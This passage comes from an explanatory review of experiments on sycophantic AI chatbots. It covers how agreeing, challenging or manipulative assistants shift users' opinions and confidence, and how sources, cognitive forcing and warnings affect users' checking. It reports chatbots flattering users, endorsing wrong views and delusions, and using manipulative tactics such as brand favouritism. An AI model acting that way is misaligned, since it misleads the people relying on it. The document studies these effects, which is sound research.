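Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people preferred approving replies, but the comparison was with a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give them. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people rated the two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini no better than the ordinary one and liked the accuracy-first version least.

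Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek advice from AI mainly when it is likely to reinforce their leanings. When asked which decisions they most wanted to discuss with a chatbot, participants mostly chose complex decisions and ones that had correct answers. AI had a larger moderating effect on participants who used it at least once a week in their own lives than on those who used it less.

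### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain also tested whether their four versions changed people's opinions. On one set of two-option questions, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user's stated view 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if that view had no effect on its answers. The ordinary version agreed 72 per cent of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 90 per cent. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test that included no user opinions.

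The table shows how the versions behaved in tests and how opinions changed among the 200 people who each discussed three policy proposals with one version. An opinion counts as stronger if it moved away from the middle of the scale.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault | Opinion changed | Opinion grew stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
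| Accuracy-first | 20% | 19% | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 25% | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

The share of discussions that changed an opinion hardly varied between the versions, but the study was too small to show that sycophancy makes no difference. A rough calculation suggests that, with about 150 discussions per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, such as 37 per cent against 53. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats each person's three discussions as if they came from three different people.

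The proportion of opinions that changed is also a limited measure, because two chatbots could change the same number of opinions while one made people more extreme and the other more moderate. Opinions grew stronger in 19 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 28 per cent of those with the ordinary one, a difference of borderline statistical significance by the same rough method.

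The clearest difference was in confidence. People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accuracy-first version than to the ordinary one. But they also lost confidence more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the mildly sycophantic or ordinary ones, so loss of confidence did not decrease steadily as sycophancy increased.

On average, people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Naveed and Fain had no group that answered the questions twice without chatting in between, so the chatbots may not have caused the increase. The study also can't show whether any of the four versions made people more moderate than they would otherwise have been.

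A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores were almost the same whichever version people had used. This result is more precise than the one on opinions, because the confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than 0.2 points between the ordinary version and any of the others.

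But the emails were a weak test of sycophancy. All four versions of the AI were told to identify problems with clarity, grammar, tone and completeness, so even the strongly sycophantic version's instructions encouraged some criticism.

### Do ordinary chatbots moderate political opinions?

The best recent evidence on politics comes from a study of spoken conversations about feminism. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their views, which separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of just thinking about the subject.

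GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" even when it had no instructions to take a side. People who initially disagreed with that position moved more, so opinions also drew closer together. According to the paper's estimates, two people who started five points apart would still be about five points apart after recording a statement, but 4.5 points apart after talking to GPT-4o.

This is similar to the narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found, but GPT-4o drew people towards one side of the debate. Whether a chatbot makes people more moderate may therefore depend on where its own answers usually fall. If they fall in the middle, it will make people on both sides more moderate.

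Many models seem to write from near the political centre. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports an analysis, led by Chalmers University of Technology before Sweden's 2026 election, of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 political issues. The models were usually near the centre of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots' answers with survey data and concluded that all the main chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "at best, questionable". Both analyses examined chatbots' answers, so neither can show how people's opinions change after reading them.

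Some experiments reduced polarisation with chatbots that behaved in ways AI assistants rarely do unless someone asks them to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots played supporters of a political party who either disagreed with a participant from their own party or agreed with one from the other party. These conversations reduced people's hostility towards the other side and their sense of how far apart the two sides were. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an opposing AI softened their views compared with people who wrote an essay.

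### A different comparison gives a different answer

These studies conflict with those that find harm partly because they make different comparisons. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic of two chatbots left choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. If they had compared only the two chatbots, they could have reported that sycophancy polarises people. But they also included decisions made without a chat, and compared with those, the more sycophantic chatbot merely failed to moderate people's choices.

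Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their large effects on people's sense of being in the right don't contradict these results.

That can't explain everything. Rathje and colleagues did have a control group, which chatted about pets, and their agreeing chatbots still made political attitudes slightly more extreme by comparison. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, players who used ordinary GPT-5.1 ended up more confident than they started, though few found the rule.

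### How strongly the chatbot agrees

The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were, which explains more of the conflict. Rathje and colleagues told their agreeing chatbots to validate and affirm people's views, and ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity in the same experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction was milder. In one conversation, a participant leaning towards the stock fund pressed the more sycophantic chatbot for advice, and it suggested splitting the money evenly.

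With the same instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.1 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 no longer moderated people at all. Without it, GPT-5.2 had moderated them at least as much as GPT-4o had.

Researchers' instructions to a chatbot therefore don't reliably show how sycophantic it is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people's behaviour in quarrels about as often as the version instructed to approve. An ordinary model may weigh the pros and cons of an investment but support the user in a quarrel with his sister.

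### Choices and confidence

The studies that find harm mostly measured attitudes, confidence or intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices. Their data show that this difference can matter. They also asked participants how certain they were that the best choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as $1.50 in the dictator game, where people decide how much of $3 to give a stranger.

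An appendix table shows that the more sycophantic chatbot pushed the two groups 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure than no chat did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So people became more confident in their original leanings, even though their choices were about as far apart as they would have been without a chat. For example, someone might give a dollar with or without the chat, but feel surer after it that giving less than half was right.

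This brings the results closer to those of Rathje and colleagues, who also found that agreeing chatbots affected certainty more than extremity. A study that recorded only choices would miss this harm, which could matter later if more confident people are less willing to listen to objections.

But ordinary chatbots did not have this effect. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, if anything, brought people's confidence in their leanings slightly closer together, and the conversations about feminism narrowed differences in opinion. So the choice of measure helps explain why strongly agreeing chatbots seem harmful in some studies and harmless in others, but it doesn't explain why ordinary ones moderate people.

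### Personal stakes

People may be easier to mislead when they want to be right about something that matters to them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could do more harm when identity or self-image is involved. Their participants had only just formed their leanings, and probably few of them cared deeply about how many tables to count.

The evidence for this is weak. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in tasks with a moral or social side and by 0.16 in the others, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30). Most of these tasks also involved small sums or invented policies, which are a poor substitute for a real personal conflict, such as a falling-out with a sister.

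Other results point the opposite way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found a smaller difference between the effects of approval and disapproval when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, though the disputes and the format also differed. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o brought participants' opinions on feminism closer together, even though feminism matters a lot to many people. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the chatbot's behaviour the same.

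### Whether the answer still includes the other side

The best-supported explanation is that agreeing chatbots moderate people when they still mention reasons on the other side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of considerations in a chat that supported the person's leaning predicted the chat's effect on choices better than ratings of agreement did, and ratings of flattery predicted it least. That share also predicted the effect when the researchers rated only the chatbot's first replies to the ready-made messages, which participants had not yet influenced. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that people who hold firmly to their leaning draw more supporting points out of a chatbot.

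The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In the number game, players were most likely to find the rule when they saw random examples, which often contradicted their guess. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' live chats, the approving chatbot seldom raised the other person's point of view.

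A chatbot can evidently flatter people while giving them reasons to reconsider their views. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot avoided really challenging the user, even if it did so by softening its disagreement. By that standard, 98 per cent of the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position were sycophantic, yet people's opinions moved towards GPT-4o's usual position. Across the whole experiment, sycophancy was associated with how much people felt the chatbot agreed with them, but not with how much their opinions changed. There were few non-sycophantic conversations to compare, so the experiment could have missed a modest association.

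A rough calculation suggests that a chatbot stops moderating people when about 80 per cent of the considerations it raises are supporting ones, or four for every opposing one. This assumes that the moderating effect keeps shrinking at the rate seen in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where most of it disappeared when the supporting share rose from 62 to 77 per cent. At the same rate, a chatbot that raised only supporting considerations would push choices apart by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. This last figure is a guess, because neither chatbot in the experiment was that one-sided on average.

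Even this explanation lacks a decisive test. The extra instruction made the chatbot more flattering and more agreeable as well as more one-sided, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these changes. A better test would give everyone the same agreeing answer and add an opposing consideration for half of them. For example, everyone with a question about heating would read that cold walls take a long time to warm up, but only half would also read that a warm house loses heat faster.

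## Do users think harder when the assistant disagrees?

People write longer and more detailed replies to a chatbot that challenges them than to one that agrees. That doesn't prove they are checking their own view, because people also write a lot when they defend themselves. They can also deal with an objection by deciding that the assistant is wrong.

### A relationship problem and three chatbots

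Hall and Hart tested this in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model without special instructions.

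People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret this as greater cognitive engagement, meaning more effort to reason about the problem and explain it for oneself. Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

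The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and engagement. So people seem to put less thought into a conversation with an ordinary assistant than they would with one that challenged them.

None of these measures shows that people checked anything. People's feeling that they have learned something is a poor guide, because participants in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' study felt this after hearing arguments for mostly false conspiracy theories.

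The length of a reply depends partly on what the chatbot has just written. Lee imagines someone who wonders whether they are right not to contact a partner first. One chatbot answers that their feelings are justified, and the other asks what they would lose by not getting in touch. People would write more to the second chatbot because a question calls for an answer more than reassurance does, even if it never made them doubt themselves.

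Even a thoughtful reply can be one-sided. This person might answer by describing the last four times they made the first move and how little came of it. They would be thinking hard, but only about reasons to stay silent. Edwards and Smith's students also raised many more objections to arguments they disliked, but it isn't clear that they judged those arguments any better.

Researchers could measure checking more directly by counting how often people raise points against their own position. They could also use problems with known answers and test whether a challenge makes people give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Trouche and colleagues found that it did when people's own arguments were presented to them as somebody else's. So disagreement can prompt checking, at least on logic problems and when it seems to come from another person.

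### Arguing back

People may argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change participants' minds. It told some participants it was a person and others that it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The AI also persuaded them more than it persuaded those who thought it was a person.

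Tomaino's explanation is that arguing strengthens the view a person already holds. If someone recommends evening exercise to a person who prefers mornings, that person might reply that it is easier to get motivated early, which gives them another reason for their preference. People enjoy changing someone's mind, but they expect an AI to be hard to persuade, so they see less point in trying.

When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a single message that participants could not reply to, as one would expect if the advantage came from people's reluctance to argue.

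This casts doubt on whether the longer replies in Hall and Hart's experiment show harder thinking. If people wrote more because they were defending themselves, the challenging chatbot may have left some of them more attached to their original view. The two sets of results are compatible, because Hall and Hart compared different chatbots, while Tomaino and Jung compared a supposed AI with a supposed human. People could argue more with a challenging chatbot than with a validating one and still argue less than they would with a friend.

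People who argue less with an AI aren't necessarily checking its claims more. Tomaino writes that people listened to the AI instead of arguing, but they would write fewer rebuttals whether they were silently weighing its objections or couldn't be bothered to answer them. Being easier to persuade is an improvement only if the AI is right.

### Doubting the view or doubting the assistant

Disagreement might make users think harder because it creates the kind of conflict that prompts coherence checking. But users can resolve that conflict by doubting either their own view or the assistant, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change they can.

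When a chatbot contradicts its user, distrusting the chatbot often requires less change to the user's beliefs than accepting what it says. Most users have heard that chatbots make things up, and dismissing one doesn't risk offending a friend.

*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, from the French business school IESEG, describes three experiments by one of the school's researchers and Silvia Dello Russo. When events had gone as people expected, they tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions from an AI, often assuming that it was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had upset their understanding of the situation, they no longer reacted this way, but they also stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. The surprise made them more open to the AI's advice but not necessarily better at judging it.

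Distrusting the assistant can be reasonable, as it was for the doctor who thought less of an unwelcome study. Suppose a user is sure of her view to degree *p*, and thinks there is a probability *r* that the assistant knows the answer, in which case it always gives it. Otherwise it is equally likely to agree or disagree with her. After it contradicts her, the probability that she is right is

P(right | contradicted) = ½*p*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + ½(1 − *r*)]

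The top line is the probability that she is right and the assistant contradicts her, and the bottom line is the total probability that it contradicts her. The table shows how much different users should change their confidence in their own view and in the assistant.

| Sure of her view before | Thought the assistant knew | Sure of her view after | Thinks the assistant knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 14% | 76% |
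| 90% | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| 99% | 80% | 92% | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 17% |

When the assistant disagrees with a user who was only 60 per cent sure of her view, she should abandon that view and trust the assistant almost as much as before. If she was 99 per cent sure, she should keep her view and conclude that the assistant probably didn't know.

An assistant's objection does least for the users who are most confident in a mistake, like the student in Bo and colleagues' experiment who was certain that a program was not overfitting. If the assistant has agreed with a user for weeks, it may have raised their confidence and made its eventual objection less effective, unless its agreement has also increased their trust in it.

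A user can lose confidence in both her own view and the assistant, as in the middle rows of the table. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues' participants became less certain after talking to chatbots they considered biased. Aydin and Malle (2024) also treat being persuaded by an AI and trusting it as separate in *Dissociated Responses to AI*.

However, an average can hide very different reactions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people who switch sides after reading an AI's answer, people whose view weakens, strengthens or stays the same, and people who move away from the AI's position. If a disagreeing chatbot weakened most people's views but strengthened a few, average certainty would fall, and the average alone would not show that some people had become more certain.

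### Reasons, tone and trust

Giving reasons seems to help most, as it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories and election fraud. A user can dismiss a bare contradiction by distrusting its source. But if the assistant explains that a warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, the user can check that against their experience that hot coffee cools faster than lukewarm coffee, whatever they think of chatbots.

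How an assistant challenges people may also matter. *Designed to Agree* describes work by Hruschka and Appel where chatbots that challenged people constructively reduced polarisation, including in how people felt about those who disagreed with them. People also became more intellectually humble and more willing to talk to human opponents afterwards, although they knew they had been talking to an AI. If humility helps people notice bad advice, as a small study by Rządeczka and colleagues suggested, such chatbots might also help them judge later answers.

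A constructive challenge differs from a blunt one in both content and tone, so these results don't show that tone alone makes the difference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied tone separately and found that it did not significantly change the gap between approval and criticism. If a friendly tone made criticism much more persuasive, that gap should have been wider, unless the friendly tone also weakened approval.

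McVerry reports that a more conversational chatbot weakens what Liao and Sundar call the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to believe that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Users might then consider its objections more fairly. But people in their study also trusted wrong information more, so a conversational assistant that objected by mistake could do more harm than a less conversational one.

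People sometimes side with an AI that contradicts someone. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 Americans had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them and consulted an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

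Here the AI contradicted the doctor's view, so the patients had less of their own to defend. That may explain why the disagreement counted against the doctor, but people may also have trusted the AI's medical knowledge or thought less of a doctor who seemed to need help. Researchers could test whether defending one's own view makes the difference by asking half of their participants to write down an opinion before seeing the same AI answer.

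People might also accept a correction more easily if they haven't stated their view. If the man with the gas heating had asked a neutral question, the correct answer would still have conflicted with his belief. He would have noticed the conflict without the assistant telling him he was wrong, and he would have had no stated position to defend.

An assistant that does know the user's view can begin by conceding what is right in it. It could tell the man that cold walls do take a long time to warm up and that the boiler will have to work hard in the evening. It could then explain that a house kept warm still loses more heat over the whole day. He could accept this correction while keeping the parts of his view that are true. On Sperber and colleagues' account, this should be easier than admitting he was wrong about everything, because it requires a smaller change to his beliefs.

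An assistant that readily concedes points may seem open to persuasion. This could be a drawback, because Tomaino and Jung's participants argued more with an AI once they thought it could be persuaded. None of these experiments tested concessions, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### An assistant that always objects

Suppose the man with the gas heating has a neighbour who turns his off when he goes to work, believing that this saves gas. Both men consult an assistant that always disagrees. It tells the first man that a warm house loses more heat, and it warns the neighbour that his boiler will have to run at full power every evening. Both objections are true, but only the first man is wrong. Neither man can tell whether he is right from the fact that the assistant objected, because it would have objected either way.

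A contrary assistant is as likely to object to a correct view as to a mistaken one, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does agreement from an assistant that always agrees. The invented figures below are for a case where half of the users are right.

| Assistant | Objects to users who are wrong | Objects to users who are right | Chance user is right after agreement | Chance user is right after objection |
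|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | 50% | Never objects |
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | Never agrees | 50% |
| Objects too readily | 90% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Objects mainly to errors | 80% | 10% | 82% | 11% |

An assistant that objects too readily gives users little information when it objects, but its agreement is informative because it seldom agrees with someone who is wrong. GPT-4o approved too readily in Reddit disputes, so only its criticism was informative.

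Deferring to an assistant that always disagrees is worse than ignoring it when most users are right. If 80 of 100 people choose the correct one of two answers, and everyone switches when the assistant objects, an assistant that always objects leaves only 20 people with the right answer. An assistant that objects mainly to errors, say to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 correct ones, leaves 88.

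A contrary assistant can still remind people of things they have overlooked. The man with the heating would have been better off with one, because its objection contained the fact he needed. But his neighbour would have heard only a misleading fact, and would have had to work out for himself that it didn't show what the assistant implied.

In Batista and Griffiths' number game, players found the rule about half as often when the chatbot chose every example to contradict them as when it gave random examples. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, where partners took a random side, participants had much more to think about but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

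Lee argues that an assistant that always objects is as useless as one that always agrees, and that users need one that points out evidence they have missed. This is harder than disagreeing, because the assistant has to detect when the user is wrong.

Tests of less agreeable assistants don't always measure whether users think harder. De la Rosa and Madisetti, whose work Lee also describes, ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs, using 16 scenarios drawn from clinical practice. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies affirming a delusion by 73.8 per cent. Adding a step in which the model checked itself before replying increased the reduction to 77 per cent.

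This would be a large improvement for people in that situation, though the researchers did not test it on real users. Every simulated user was deluded, so a model that contradicted everyone would have scored perfectly. A fuller test would include users with unusual but true beliefs, such as someone who rightly suspects their employer of reading their messages, and count how often the model tells them they are mistaken.

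### Would people keep using it?

Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the challenging chatbot, and Naveed and Fain's users rated the accuracy-first version lowest. Lee therefore doubts that companies will make challenging assistants the default, even if they can build them.

Both experiments were short, and people who keep using a challenging assistant might come to value it after its objections have proved right a few times. This could happen only if the assistant objects mainly to errors. Users would presumably learn to ignore an assistant that objects to everything, as the doctor learns to ignore the colleague who praises everything.

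People also don't always want their thinking tested. Lee points out that someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort on a bad day may find an accurate objection cruel. But comfort and advice are hard to separate. In October 2026, the South Korean government published a survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI in the country. Of these users, 44.1 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8 per cent of that group said they had followed its advice on a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

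Lee proposes that companies let users choose how much an assistant challenges them, and that assistants agree less readily by default in counselling and when a user faces an important decision. The default would matter more than the choice, because people who are sure they are right have little reason to ask for a challenge.

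## Which other changes to an assistant's answers make users check them?

An assistant that agrees with its users can still give them a reason to check its answer. It might mention the strongest objection to their view, link to its sources, or ask for their reasoning before it replies. Researchers have tested several changes like these, with mixed results. Explaining the answer can make people accept more mistakes.

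Most of these experiments used AI advice that was sometimes wrong, whether or not it matched what people already thought. A remedy that works in those experiments may work less well when the AI agrees with the user.

### Finding evidence without knowing the user's view

An assistant that ignores what users think can't choose evidence to suit them, as with the random sequences in Batista and Griffiths' number game. A chat assistant could do this by first rewriting the user's message as a neutral question, such as which way of heating a house uses less gas.

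Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that models were more sycophantic when users stated a view in the first person. Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. These tests scored the models' replies, so they don't show whether users got any better at judging them.

Users also influence an assistant through everything else they write. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items for imagined survival situations, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. GPT-4o recommended more wrong items to people whose first rankings contained more of them.

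Halfway through the study, about half the participants learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. The others learned general prompt-writing tips. After the training against sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely to copy people's wrong items into the same positions. But it did not repeat significantly fewer of their mistakes overall, and the final rankings of participants who had this training were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had watched a video about sycophancy, so the study can't show whether the training was better than no training.

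Users could also try to judge their own argument as if somebody else had made it. Trouche and colleagues' participants did this unknowingly, but an assistant can't recreate that situation without deceiving its users. It could ask them what they would say to a friend who made the same argument, but they would still agree with the conclusion.

### Agreeing, but with the strongest objection

An answer that includes the strongest objection reminds people what to check it against, even if the assistant goes on to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot seems to have moderated people's choices in this way, but their experiment did not test the effect of objections separately.

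A weak objection could do harm. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who read weak attacks on a belief, along with replies to them, later resisted stronger attacks better. He compared this to inoculation. Suppose the assistant told the man with the gas heating that some people worry about wearing out the boiler, but that modern boilers can easily run all day. The man would think he had heard the other side, and might be harder to convince if somebody later mentioned the coffee.

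A sycophantic assistant is a poor judge of which objection is strongest. Developers could have a second model look for problems with the user's claim without telling it that the claim came from the user.

### Explanations and sources

Kubsch cites a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Explanations had this effect even though they give people something to check, which ought to help them catch mistakes.

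Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same with answers from recent chatbots. They gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table's last two columns give sensitivity and threshold, calculated from the shares of answers people accepted.

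| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Some sensitivities are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a trial run, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but when an answer came with both sources and an explanation, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when it came with neither.

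Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. This may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they did not.

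The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots do not always provide. Links raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of seven even when the answer was wrong.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million, just under half of South America's total of about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent. They evidently check to some extent whether an answer is coherent, although most still missed or ignored the contradiction. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of explanation went with different questions.

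Since few people open sources, an assistant could show at a glance how well supported its claims are. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a display of "provenance density", a measure of how much independent evidence backs the claims in a text. Without any display, 81 participants could not reliably tell accurate summaries from invented ones, but when they saw the provenance density, they rated the accurate ones 4.15 points higher, a very large effect (*d* = 1.82).

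However, the researchers had set the display to show strong support for every accurate summary and none for any invented one. When they measured the evidence for 200 real AI answers, the amount did not separate sound answers from made-up ones. Ranking the answers by evidence would put a sound one above a made-up one 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many web pages also support popular misconceptions.

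Even a perfect display of sources would not have protected the man with the gas heating. It would have shown strong support for both of the assistant's claims, which were true, but such a display can't show what the assistant left out.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

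Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. These three forcing designs gave similar results, so the table combines them. The final row is a rough calculation from the averages above it.

| Share of questions | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
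| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was right | 72% | 67% | 40% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but on the questions it got wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected a few more of its correct suggestions.

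Whether forcing improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held for an assistant that was wrong on 10 questions out of 100, forcing would lead people to answer about two more of those 10 correctly, but four or five fewer of the other 90. It would start to improve overall accuracy once the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time. This threshold is very uncertain because it depends on small differences between averages, but the example shows that more checking can make people less accurate. People also found the forcing designs more complicated to use.

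Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Asking people to answer first creates a further problem, because a sycophantic assistant can then agree with whatever they answered. To avoid this, the system would have to hide the user's answer until the assistant had written its own.

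Newer tests are not much more encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People accepted fewer flawed drafts when asked about the plan's hidden assumptions than when asked what would happen if a step changed. But neither kind of question significantly reduced mistaken acceptance compared with asking nothing. People asked about assumptions gave more accurate feedback than people asked nothing in the unadjusted results, but less accurate feedback after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

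Stating how confident the AI is seems to achieve less. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some people saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only an explanation. A sycophantic assistant might also be most confident when it agrees. Saying what would change the answer could plausibly be more useful, because users would know what to look for and wouldn't have to trust a number, but none of these experiments tested this.

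### Warnings that work against opponents

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model. The model argued against each participant's position, or took a random side if the participant was near the middle. Some participants were warned that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60), but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

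Warnings that an AI tends to agree with users have had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to approve of whatever they had done. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

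Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it slightly less objective. But people's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and they were no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may give a false sense of protection.

The results don't quite rule out a useful effect. The confidence intervals are consistent with the warnings making people feel up to 0.2 standard deviations less in the right, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be enough to matter. If ratings varied as much as in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' live chats, 0.2 would be about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Everyone also talked to the same approving chatbot, so there was no group without a chat to show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

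People may still make more use of a warning when the AI argues against them, because they already want to find a flaw and the warning shows them where to look. When the AI agrees with them, the warning lowers their opinion of the chatbot but doesn't give them the other person's side of the quarrel. The two experiments also differed in subject and wording, so they can't prove this explanation.

A warning that appears when something goes wrong might work better than a permanent banner. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, including sycophancy and favouring certain brands. When a separate AI monitoring the conversation warned people as the tactics appeared, they followed 54 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 72 per cent without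 warnings. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63 per cent, which did not differ reliably from either figure. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help.

Sycophancy was particularly hard to notice. Across all the groups, people flagged only 4 per cent of sycophantic replies as manipulative and followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with them. Each group had about 30 people, too few to show how well the warnings worked against sycophancy specifically.

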